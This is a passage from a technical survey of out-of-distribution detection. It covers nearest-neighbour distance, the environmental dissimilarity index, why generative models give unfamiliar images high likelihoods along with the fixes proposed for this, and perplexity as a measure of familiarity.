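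New topics within one domain were much harder to detect. When Uppaal and colleagues split a news collection by topic and treated some topics as unfamiliar, the AUROC fell to 0.816, and the detector accepted 85 percent of the unfamiliar items as familiar. Fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the familiar topics raised the AUROC to 0.925.

But fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the domain changed. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts by topic, the AUROC for one of the other collections, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, fell from 1.000 to 0.922. Before fine-tuning, all newsgroup posts formed one tight cluster, with an average angle of 1.5 degrees between the centres of different topics. Fine-tuning increased the average angle to 91 degrees, and unfamiliar texts could then fall between topics. A system that has to detect both kinds of novelty might work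 best with both versions of the model.

The distances in this study are to the newsgroup posts, the training data for the task. RoBERTa was pretrained on far more varied text, so a film review can be far from every newsgroup post and still resemble much of the pretraining data.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Nearest-neighbour distance has performed less well on later benchmarks, partly because they include harder test data. *OpenOOD* (2022) separates near-OOD data, which differ from the training data only in their classes, from far-OOD data, which also look obviously different. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), most earlier test sets were far-OOD. On this benchmark's ImageNet test, *OODD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for nearest-neighbour distance on far-OOD images and 0.71 on near-OOD images. The energy score, which uses only a classifier's outputs, reached 0.89 and 0.76 respectively.

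Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an even harder set from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. It contains 655 validation images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors on eight networks. Nearest-neighbour distance was not the best detector on any network. It accepted between 75 and 92 percent of these images as in-distribution, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.78. Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings did better on all eight networks, and the plain version did better on seven, which reverses the result from 2022. Every combination of detector and network accepted at least 64 percent of the images.

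These images came through the same collection process as the training images, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes. If it includes other Denison barbs with the wrong label, a short nearest-neighbour distance is accurate because the image is close to the training data, even though the classifier has no correct label for it.

The best detector also depends on the network and the size of the shift. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for small shifts. NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's outputs, became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores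 were mostly those that measure how much of an embedding is lost when it is reconstructed from the main directions of the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from the geometry of its training embeddings, without any OOD data.

Outside image classification, the method can do barely better than chance. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as refractive index or stiffness. They held out groups such as carbides or cubic crystals as unfamiliar materials, and tested 264 combinations of property, network and group. Distance to the 20th neighbour had an average AUROC of 0.512. The best detector, cosine similarity to the single nearest training example, reached only 0.531.

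Better detectors would help in some of these cases but not in most. Even classifiers that Yu and colleagues trained with the correct labels to separate familiar from unfamiliar embeddings averaged only 0.54, so in most settings the embeddings evidently contained little usable information about the difference. Predicting a number depends less on grouping inputs by type than classifying them does. Many of the held-out materials were also not especially difficult to predict, since the error was higher for them than for familiar materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. Within those 153, distance-based detectors did better where the error had grown more.

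### The dissimilarity index in environmental mapping

Environmental scientists use nearest-neighbour distance to decide which parts of a map to trust. A model might learn to predict a soil property from climate data at a few hundred field sites, then produce a map of a whole continent, including mountains and deserts where nobody took samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index that identifies such places. Each input variable is first put on a common scale by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation, then multiplied by its importance in the model. The index for a location z is the distance to the nearest training site divided by the average distance between pairs of training sites:

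DI(z) = minᵢ d(z, xᵢ) / d̄

If the nearest training site is 2.46 away and training sites are 2.29 apart on average, the index is 1.07. A value of 0 means the conditions at the new location are identical to those at a training site. The importance weights make differences that matter to the model count for more, which is part of what an encoder does for images.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute each training site's index using only sites from the other parts, and set the threshold at the value that 95 percent of sites fall below. Locations below the threshold form the model's "area of applicability", where the error should on average match the cross-validation error.

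The 95 percent level comes from 972 simulations of environmental variables across Europe, in which the true value was known everywhere. In one case with 50 training sites and values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The actual error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside. The index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and disagreement between its trees did not follow the true error.

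The result depends on how the data are split for cross-validation. In a second example, 500 training sites formed 50 tight clusters. Splitting the sites at random gave an estimated error of 0.021, because each test site had near-copies of itself in the training data. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimate of 0.039 and a higher threshold, which made the area of applicability considerably larger. The actual errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043. Each estimate was close to the actual error in its own area, but the estimate from random splitting would be too low for the larger area.

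Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the index and the error in real problems, because their simulated variables depended entirely on the climate data. A model may also do well at a distant location by luck. Like any k = 1 score, the index treats places as covered even if they resemble only one isolated training site. A later version of their software therefore also counts the training points within the threshold distance, which *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) calls the local data point density.

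### Removing the nearest training images

If distance to the nearest training example determined how well a model does, removing the closest examples should ruin its performance. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. It does well on test sets designed to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, such as ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. But CLIP's training data come from the web and include many drawings. About 3.1 percent of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a web collection used to train versions of CLIP, while 0.04 percent had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set.

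CLIP classified sketches more accurately when its training data contained a similar image. It got about 35 percent right when the closest training image had a cosine similarity of 0.38, and up to 69 percent when the closest image was nearly identical. This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches caused the difference, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn.

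Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP on altered data. They started with about 200 million images from LAION and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the closest ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was closer to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images, or 4 percent of the total. Each sketch's nearest neighbour in CLIP's training data was then exactly as far away as its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's.

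Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A model trained only on ImageNet and equally accurate on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14 percent. Models can therefore differ in accuracy by about 30 points even when their training sets have identical nearest-neighbour distances to the test data. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, removing 5.7 million images in the same way lowered accuracy only from 72.9 to 69.5 percent.

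Mayilvahanan and colleagues credit the scale and diversity of the web data. But the experiment did not remove all drawings. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could remain in the training data, and CLIP may have combined what it learned from them with what it learned from photographs of dogs. The distance to one neighbour would not reflect this indirect help.

Removing the 100 million training images least similar to the test set left accuracy about the same, while removing the most similar images reduced it much more than removing images at random.

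### Exact matches in text

For text, one can look for exact matches without an encoder. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram overlap is the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the training data. Suppose the training mail includes "the meeting is moved to Friday at noon" and a new message reads "the meeting is moved to Thursday at noon". Three of the new message's six 3-grams match, an overlap of 50 percent. One of its four 5-grams matches, an overlap of 25 percent, and the full eight-word message has no match.

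The best n-gram length, n, depends on the purpose. Almost any ordinary English text overlaps heavily with a large corpus when n is 2 or 3, while long matches usually indicate copying. Developers can therefore use long n-grams to check whether test questions have leaked into the training data. They can also use the same counts as a check on perplexity.

Searching a large corpus for every n-gram would be slow without an index. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. A search can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes only about 40 steps even for a trillion tokens. The same index can find the longest passage that a new text shares with the corpus.

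Exact matching detects a single changed digit in an invoice, which an embedding may not reflect. Unlike embeddings, though, it can't detect similar meaning in different words. "We'll now meet on Thursday at midday" shares no 3-gram with the training message about Friday, though the meaning is close, and a translation would usually share none either. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a text's content is new. The method also requires the training corpus, which most developers of large language models do not release.

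### Distances in many dimensions

Adding training data reduces nearest-neighbour distances slowly in high dimensions. If n points are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions, the average volume per point is 1/n of the total, and a cube of that volume has sides proportional to n^(−1/d). The typical distance to the nearest point shrinks at the same rate. In two dimensions, a thousandfold increase in data reduces this distance by 97 percent. In 100 dimensions, the same increase reduces it by about 7 percent, and halving it would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as much data.

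Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, which is called distance concentration. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 1,000 dimensions, about 95 percent of random pairs of unit vectors are between 1.37 and 1.46 apart. Among a million random training points, the nearest to a new input is typically about 1.30 away and the farthest about 1.52. In three dimensions, those distances are about 0.002 and 2. When distances differ so little, small errors in the embeddings can change which training points count as neighbours.

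Real embeddings are a less extreme case. Their coordinates are related, so they vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. The d in these formulas should be that smaller number, the effective dimension. If embeddings were random, nearest-neighbour detectors could hardly work as well as they sometimes do.

Another problem is hubness, in which a few training points can become the nearest neighbours of a large share of all inputs. The squared distance between a new input x and a training point a is ‖x‖² + ‖a‖² − 2x·a. If the data are centred on zero, a point near the centre has a small ‖a‖², which reduces its distance to every input. By a rough calculation, the most central of 10,000 training points from a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is the nearest neighbour of about 1 percent of new inputs, 100 times the share it would have if every training point were the nearest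 neighbour equally often. Its closeness to an input is therefore poor evidence that the two have anything in common.

Normalising gives every embedding the same length, but hubs can remain if the embeddings point in similar directions, as they do in many language models. Points near the average direction are then more likely to be the nearest neighbours of other points. Centring the embeddings before normalising them reduces this effect, and a larger k makes the score less dependent on any single hub.

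## Likelihood from generative models, and why unfamiliar data can score higher

A generative model can score an input x by its log-likelihood, ln p(x), without searching the training data as nearest-neighbour distance does. For images, a low score can be a very unreliable sign that x is unfamiliar, because a model may give pictures of a completely different kind higher likelihoods than its own training images.

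### How a normalizing flow scores an image

A normalizing flow is a neural network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length, and that can also run backwards to recover x from z. Training adjusts f until the z of the training images resemble draws from a standard normal distribution, whose density p_z is easy to calculate. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

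ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Suppose the data are single numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The flow f(x) = 2x gives them a standard deviation of 1. At x = 0 the standard normal density is 0.40, but f doubles lengths, so the density of x is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. In logarithms, this is −0.92 + 0.69 = −0.23.

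Most flows for images use coupling layers, which make the volume term quick to compute. A coupling layer splits the numbers into two halves, a and b. It leaves b unchanged and feeds it to two networks, whose outputs s and t rescale and shift a to give a × exp(s) + t. Because b is unchanged, one can recompute s and t from it and undo the step. The volume term of the layer is the sum of the values in s. A flow stacks many of these layers and mixes the numbers between one layer and the next.

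Like flows, autoregressive models such as PixelCNN give an exact likelihood. They predict an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) usually give only a lower bound on the likelihood.

Flagging inputs with low density seemed reasonable because training raises the density of the training images, and since the total probability is always 1, the density has to fall somewhere else. A classifier could then refuse to answer when p(x) is low, because it probably saw few similar examples in training. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and it was still a common suggestion in 2017.

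### House numbers score higher than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using a flow called Glow. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used it to score SVHN, photographs of house numbers. They trained another on Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing, and used it to score MNIST's handwritten digits.

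Their unit was bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a difference of one bit per dimension is 2,129 nats. The averages were as follows:

| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
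| Fashion-MNIST | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |

Images of house numbers scored about 2,300 nats higher than CIFAR-10's own test images. The whole distribution of scores had moved, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way on both pairs. A Glow trained on photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA) also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers (SVHN) than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN than to ImageNet. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

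Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term was the cause. When they split the formula in two, house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first part and clearly higher on the volume term. But a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image still gave house numbers higher likelihoods. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed it.

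Nalisnick and colleagues then approximated the log density by a quadratic curve around the average image, an approximation they call crude. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average images, but pixel values vary less in SVHN, so they say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In the red, green and blue channels, the total variance over all positions was 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the constant-volume Glow, the approximation predicts higher likelihoods for the dataset with less variance, whatever the network's weights. As this account predicts, moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

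### A Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions

The same thing can happen with a perfect model. Let P be a standard normal distribution in d = 3,072 dimensions, and let Q be the same distribution with half the standard deviation in every coordinate. The log density under P is

ln p(x) = −(d/2) ln 2π − ‖x‖²/2

The average of ‖x‖² is d for samples from P and d/4 for samples from Q. The average log-likelihood under P is therefore −4,359 nats for samples from P and −3,207 for samples from Q, which is 1,152 nats higher. The standard deviation of individual scores is only 39 nats for P and 10 for Q, so a detector that flags low likelihood would have an AUROC of practically 0.

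The cross-entropy identity gives the average log-likelihood of samples from Q under P as −D(Q‖P) − H(Q), so the gap has two parts. Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by ln 2 per coordinate, which makes H(Q) 2,129 nats lower than H(P). The divergence D(Q‖P) is d(ln 2 − 3/8) = 977 nats. Samples from Q therefore score 2,129 − 977 = 1,152 nats higher on average than samples from P, because their lower entropy raises the likelihood by more than the divergence reduces it.

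Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give this as the explanation for images. If Pθ is the trained model, unfamiliar data score higher on average whenever

D(Q‖Pθ) + H(Q) < D(P‖Pθ) + H(P)

Photographs of animals and vehicles are presumably more varied than house numbers, and clothing more varied than digits, which would also explain why the effect doesn't occur when the familiar and unfamiliar datasets are swapped. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that if scores vary little, an average gap of μ implies that the unfamiliar image scores higher in most individual pairs. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random unfamiliar image outscores a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where σ² is the sum of the two score variances. In the Gaussian example, this probability is at least 99.8 percent.

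They did not measure the two terms for real images, but the 2018 results allow a rough check. A Glow trained on SVHN scored SVHN's test images at 2.06 bits per dimension. SVHN's entropy can't be higher than that, so D(Q‖Pθ) for the CIFAR-10 model is at least 2.39 − 2.06 = 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats per image. If both models' scores on their own test images are close to the true entropies, the entropy gap is 3.46 − 2.06 = 1.40 bits per dimension, about four times as large.

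But the identity holds for any model and any data, so it can't explain why D(Q‖Pθ) is so small. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so a perfect model of it should give them almost no density, which would make the divergence very large.

### Density depends on how the data are represented

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different objection that applies even to perfect models. Densities change when the same data are written in different coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, but it lowers the density in regions it stretches and raises it in regions it squeezes.

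Suppose we replace each coordinate in the Gaussian example by its percentile under P, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 1.96 becomes 0.975. P is then uniform with density 1 everywhere, so every input has a log-likelihood of 0 and the gap of 1,152 nats disappears. D(Q‖P) is still 977 nats, because KL divergence does not depend on the coordinates. The entropies change to 0 for P and −977 nats for Q.

Whether an image counts as unlikely therefore depends partly on a convention, such as the scale on which a camera records brightness. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detecting anomalies by likelihood relies on strong assumptions that users rarely state. They show that density alone doesn't guarantee correct detection, but their argument doesn't predict which datasets will score too high in the usual pixel coordinates.

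### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the model's density with the density r(x) from a second, more general model R. Averaging its logarithm over the new data cancels the entropy:

E_Q[ln pθ(x) − ln r(x)] = −D(Q‖Pθ) − H(Q) + D(Q‖R) + H(Q) = D(Q‖R) − D(Q‖Pθ)

A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio does not depend on the representation. Subtracting a background distance from the Mahalanobis distance works on the same principle.

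Cancelling the entropy isn't enough if R is a poor choice. In the Gaussian example, if R is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the log ratio averages 977 for P's samples and 1,841 for Q's. Q still looks more familiar than P because R fits Q even worse than P does. If R is instead an equal mixture of normal distributions with standard deviations of ½, 1 and 2, the averages are about 1 for P's samples and −976 for Q's. R has to fit the unfamiliar data reasonably well, although nobody knows in advance what those data will be.

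Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe two of the ways researchers have built R. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues trained the second model on randomly altered copies of the training data. In 2020, Schirrmeister and colleagues used a large collection of unrelated images instead.

Results with the first method vary widely. Its inventors reported an AUROC of 0.912 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) got only 0.299 with their own flow in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They also tried the reverse pair, training on house numbers and testing on CIFAR-10, where the ratio lowered the AUROC from 0.987 with plain likelihood to 0.302. Many earlier comparisons had left out such easy pairs, which made the repairs look better than they were.

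### Complexity correction

An ordinary file compressor can also serve as the second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that simple images had the highest likelihoods whether or not they resembled the training data. They tested this by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step.

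They also compared likelihood with the size of each image after lossless compression. Across 12 datasets, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. For separating house numbers from CIFAR-10, compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood, even though the compressor was not fitted to the training data.

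Their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher S means a more unusual image. With invented numbers, suppose a typical training image takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 after compression, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.5. Their scores are −1.6 and −1.1, so the house number now looks more unusual, although the model gives it a higher likelihood. The score is a likelihood ratio because a compressor that uses L bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L).

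For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction with the FLIF compressor raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.621 to 0.863 for faces. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble the training images, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. The result can depend heavily on the compressor. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

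The correction can also worsen a score that already worked. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tested it on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC rose from 0.165 to 0.932 for digits but fell from 1.000 to 0.490 for pure noise. Noise hardly compresses, so subtracting L removes most of the evidence that it is unfamiliar.

### Typical sets

In high dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost none of the probability because its volume is so small. The Gaussian P is densest at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it. Samples from Q lie about 28 from the origin, where P has a higher density than in the shell but produces practically no samples.

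A model's typical set contains the inputs whose surprise, −ln p(x), is close to the model's entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a detector should check whether an input is in this set, so that a likelihood that is too high counts against the input as much as one that is too low. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images of house numbers, which fits the idea that these images have high density but lie outside the typical set.

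Their test works on a batch of inputs:

1. Estimate the entropy by averaging −ln p(x) over the training data.
2. Average −ln p(x) over the batch and take the absolute difference from the entropy.
3. Repeat step 2 for many random batches of the same size from held-out familiar data, and set the threshold at the value that 99 percent of them fall below.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference is above the threshold.

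With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1 percent of familiar batches. An ordinary t-test on the average likelihoods did about as well. Serrà and colleagues tried a similar two-sided score on single images, and its AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers but only 0.458 for faces.

The test can't detect unfamiliar data whose likelihoods match those of the training data. In the Gaussian example, a vector with 1 in every coordinate is exactly √3,072 from the origin, so its log-likelihood equals the average for P. A broken sensor that returned this vector every time would pass the test. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note more generally that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the new data, so a larger divergence can cancel out a lower entropy.

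This happens with real images too. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 images overlapped almost completely. The result also depends on the model. With 25 pictures of letters per batch, the test flagged every batch with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, but only 1 percent of batches with a PixelCNN trained on the same data. Maximum mean discrepancy, which also used the images themselves, detected the letters every time with the PixelCNN and batches of ten.

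### Thin peaks with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues also ask why flows give high likelihoods to images they never generate, but they explain it by the shape of the density. Probability is density times volume, so a very high peak can contain almost no probability if it is thin enough.

Their example is a mixture of two normal distributions in three dimensions. The main one is wide in two directions and thin in the third, while the second is wide in one direction and thin in the other two. If the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.0001 in the thin ones, and the second distribution has a weight of 0.001, then the mixture's density is about ten times as high at the second distribution's centre as at the main one's, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the second distribution.

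The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of wide directions around it. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complicated ones, so they have a lower intrinsic dimension and a model can place a thin peak on them. This explains why house numbers can score too high under a model of CIFAR-10 but not the other way round. If a model of house numbers gave the more complicated CIFAR-10 images a high density, that density would cover so much volume that the model would generate them.

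The corresponding fix uses two thresholds. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to z noticeably changes the image.

On a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936. It left the AUROC for the reverse pair at 0.987, whereas the likelihood ratio and complexity correction had both lowered it. For faces it reached only 0.655. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the best combination of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which no one could choose without examples of the unfamiliar data.

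### Poor fit and low-level features

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the models fit the data badly. They assume that the distributions of animal photographs and house-number photographs do not overlap, so a perfect model would give the house numbers no density. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge, D(Q‖Pθ) would then be infinite. The measured likelihoods are finite and high, so poor fit must be at least part of the cause.

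The error can be extremely small, though. The CIFAR-10 model scored house numbers about 700 nats lower than a model trained on them did. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 assigned a share of e^(−707), or about 10^(−307), of its probability to the SVHN model's distribution, it would score house numbers at 2.39 bits per dimension, just as Glow did. In practice it would never generate a house number, and its score on CIFAR-10 would not measurably change.

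Training can't correct an error like this. Maximising the likelihood of the training data minimises D(P‖Pθ), which is almost unaffected by the model's density where there are no training data, whereas detection depends on D(Q‖Pθ). Poor fit and thin peaks therefore overlap as explanations, because a thin peak in the wrong place is a poor fit that barely raises the training loss.

Kamkari and colleagues nevertheless reject poor fit as the main cause. They found that unfamiliar images scored higher than even the models' own generated samples, which by definition come from the model's distribution, so a gap between the model and its training data does not fully explain the high scores. But the generated images also scored lower than real images from the training distribution. If the fit were perfect, the two would have the same range of scores, so this difference is evidence of poor fit.

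None of this explains why the misplaced density should fall on house numbers. In 2020, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson offered a reason that Kamkari and colleagues adopt. The design of flows for images leads them to learn local features such as sharp edges and the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Images of house numbers also have these features, and they contain large smooth areas where each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. A model that has learned mostly local rules will therefore give these images a high likelihood, even though its training data contained no digits.

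One remedy is to train the flow on embeddings that capture more of each image's content, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. This makes the likelihood less sensitive to local detail, but the score then depends on the encoder, as cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour distance do.

### Adding more noise to less familiar images

Kim and Yoon (2026) change the image instead of the score in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. If house numbers score too high because their entropy is low, adding noise should help by raising it. In the Gaussian example, adding independent noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate raises Q's variance from 0.25 to 0.25 + s², so Q's samples score lower than P's once s exceeds 0.87.

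Kim and Yoon first added noise only to house numbers and scored them with flows trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, or between two and three of the 256 brightness levels, was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. Few people would notice such a change. The result supports the entropy explanation, but noise also increases D(Q‖Pθ), so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two terms.

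In use, nobody knows which inputs are unfamiliar, so the method sets the noise by similarity:

1. Turn the training images into embeddings with ResNet-152, a network already trained on ImageNet, and store them.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity, λ, between the new image's embedding and any stored one.
3. Add normal noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to every pixel value.
4. Score the noisy image by its log-likelihood under the flow.

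An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.75 gets noise of 0.1. Kim and Yoon tested this on ten pairs of datasets against several earlier repairs, using the same type of flow throughout. The AUROCs for five of the pairs were as follows, with the training data named first:

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
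|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality, single images | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood after added noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

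The earlier repairs all helped with house numbers, but each did worse than plain likelihood on at least one other pair. Added noise worked on all five pairs, but the similarity that sets the noise did as well or better without any flow on nine of the ten pairs. This similarity is equivalent to nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1, computed by an encoder trained on over a million photographs. The other repairs in the table did not use such an encoder, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method beats similarity alone.

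Kim and Yoon also tried a version that gives the flow only noise instead of the image, with the strength still set by λ. It did slightly better than the full method on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.994. They take this as evidence that entropy, more than content, determines the likelihood. A simpler reading of the high AUROC is that the score is the similarity in another form, because the strength of the noise depends only on λ and the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood.

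To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced λ with random numbers that were only moderately informative (AUROC about 0.76). Using these numbers to set the noise raised the AUROC to 0.82 for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. But plain likelihood reaches 0.997 on the same pair, so the noise had removed much of the signal.

A test on altered MNIST digits shows more fairly what the flow contributes. The full method beat similarity alone by at most about 0.01 AUROC on changes such as fog or added stripes, which alter the entropy of the images. On digits that were only rotated, both scores had an AUROC of 0.62.

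## Perplexity as a measure of how familiar a text is

A language model's log-likelihood for a text falls with every token, so a long ordinary text can score lower than a short strange one. Perplexity removes this effect of length by averaging over tokens. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose four tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. Their surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, which average 2.073, so the perplexity is e^2.073 ≈ 7.95. A model that gave eight tokens an equal chance at every position would have a perplexity of 8, so this model was on average about that uncertain. The last token supplies almost half of the total surprise. If its probability were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the perplexity would be 25.

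Perplexities from two models are comparable only if both split text into tokens in the same way. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100 as a single token. If another model splits it into two tokens and the first makes the second certain, the perplexity is 10, although the word is just as unlikely. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity, because the first tokens, which have little context, make up more of the text.

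To get a single perplexity for a dataset, one can average the perplexities of its texts, or average the surprise over all tokens and then exponentiate. For two texts of equal length with perplexities of 10 and 1,000, the first method gives 505 and the second gives 100. A few garbled texts can therefore dominate an average of perplexities.

Using perplexity to measure familiarity assumes that a model gives low probability to text that is poorly represented in its training data. But perplexity also rises when text is inherently hard to predict, which follows from the cross-entropy identity. It is still attractive because it takes one pass through the model and requires neither an encoder nor the training data.

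### Prompts with lower perplexity

An early test of the assumption concerned prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to do with an input. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) investigated why similar prompts can give very different results. The language model OPT 175B sorted news stories from the AG News dataset by topic with 40.9 percent accuracy when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 percent when asked "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

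Their hypothesis was that a model does better with wording that is common in its training data. They could not test this by counting, because only 9 of their 108 prompts for AG News appeared word for word in OPT's training data, so they used perplexity instead. For each task, they wrote a few prompts by hand, paraphrased them with GPT-3, and translated the results into other languages and back, which gave them between 94 and 178 prompts. They averaged each prompt's perplexity over 1,000 inputs, including the input but not the answer. The correlations between perplexity and accuracy were as follows:

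| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

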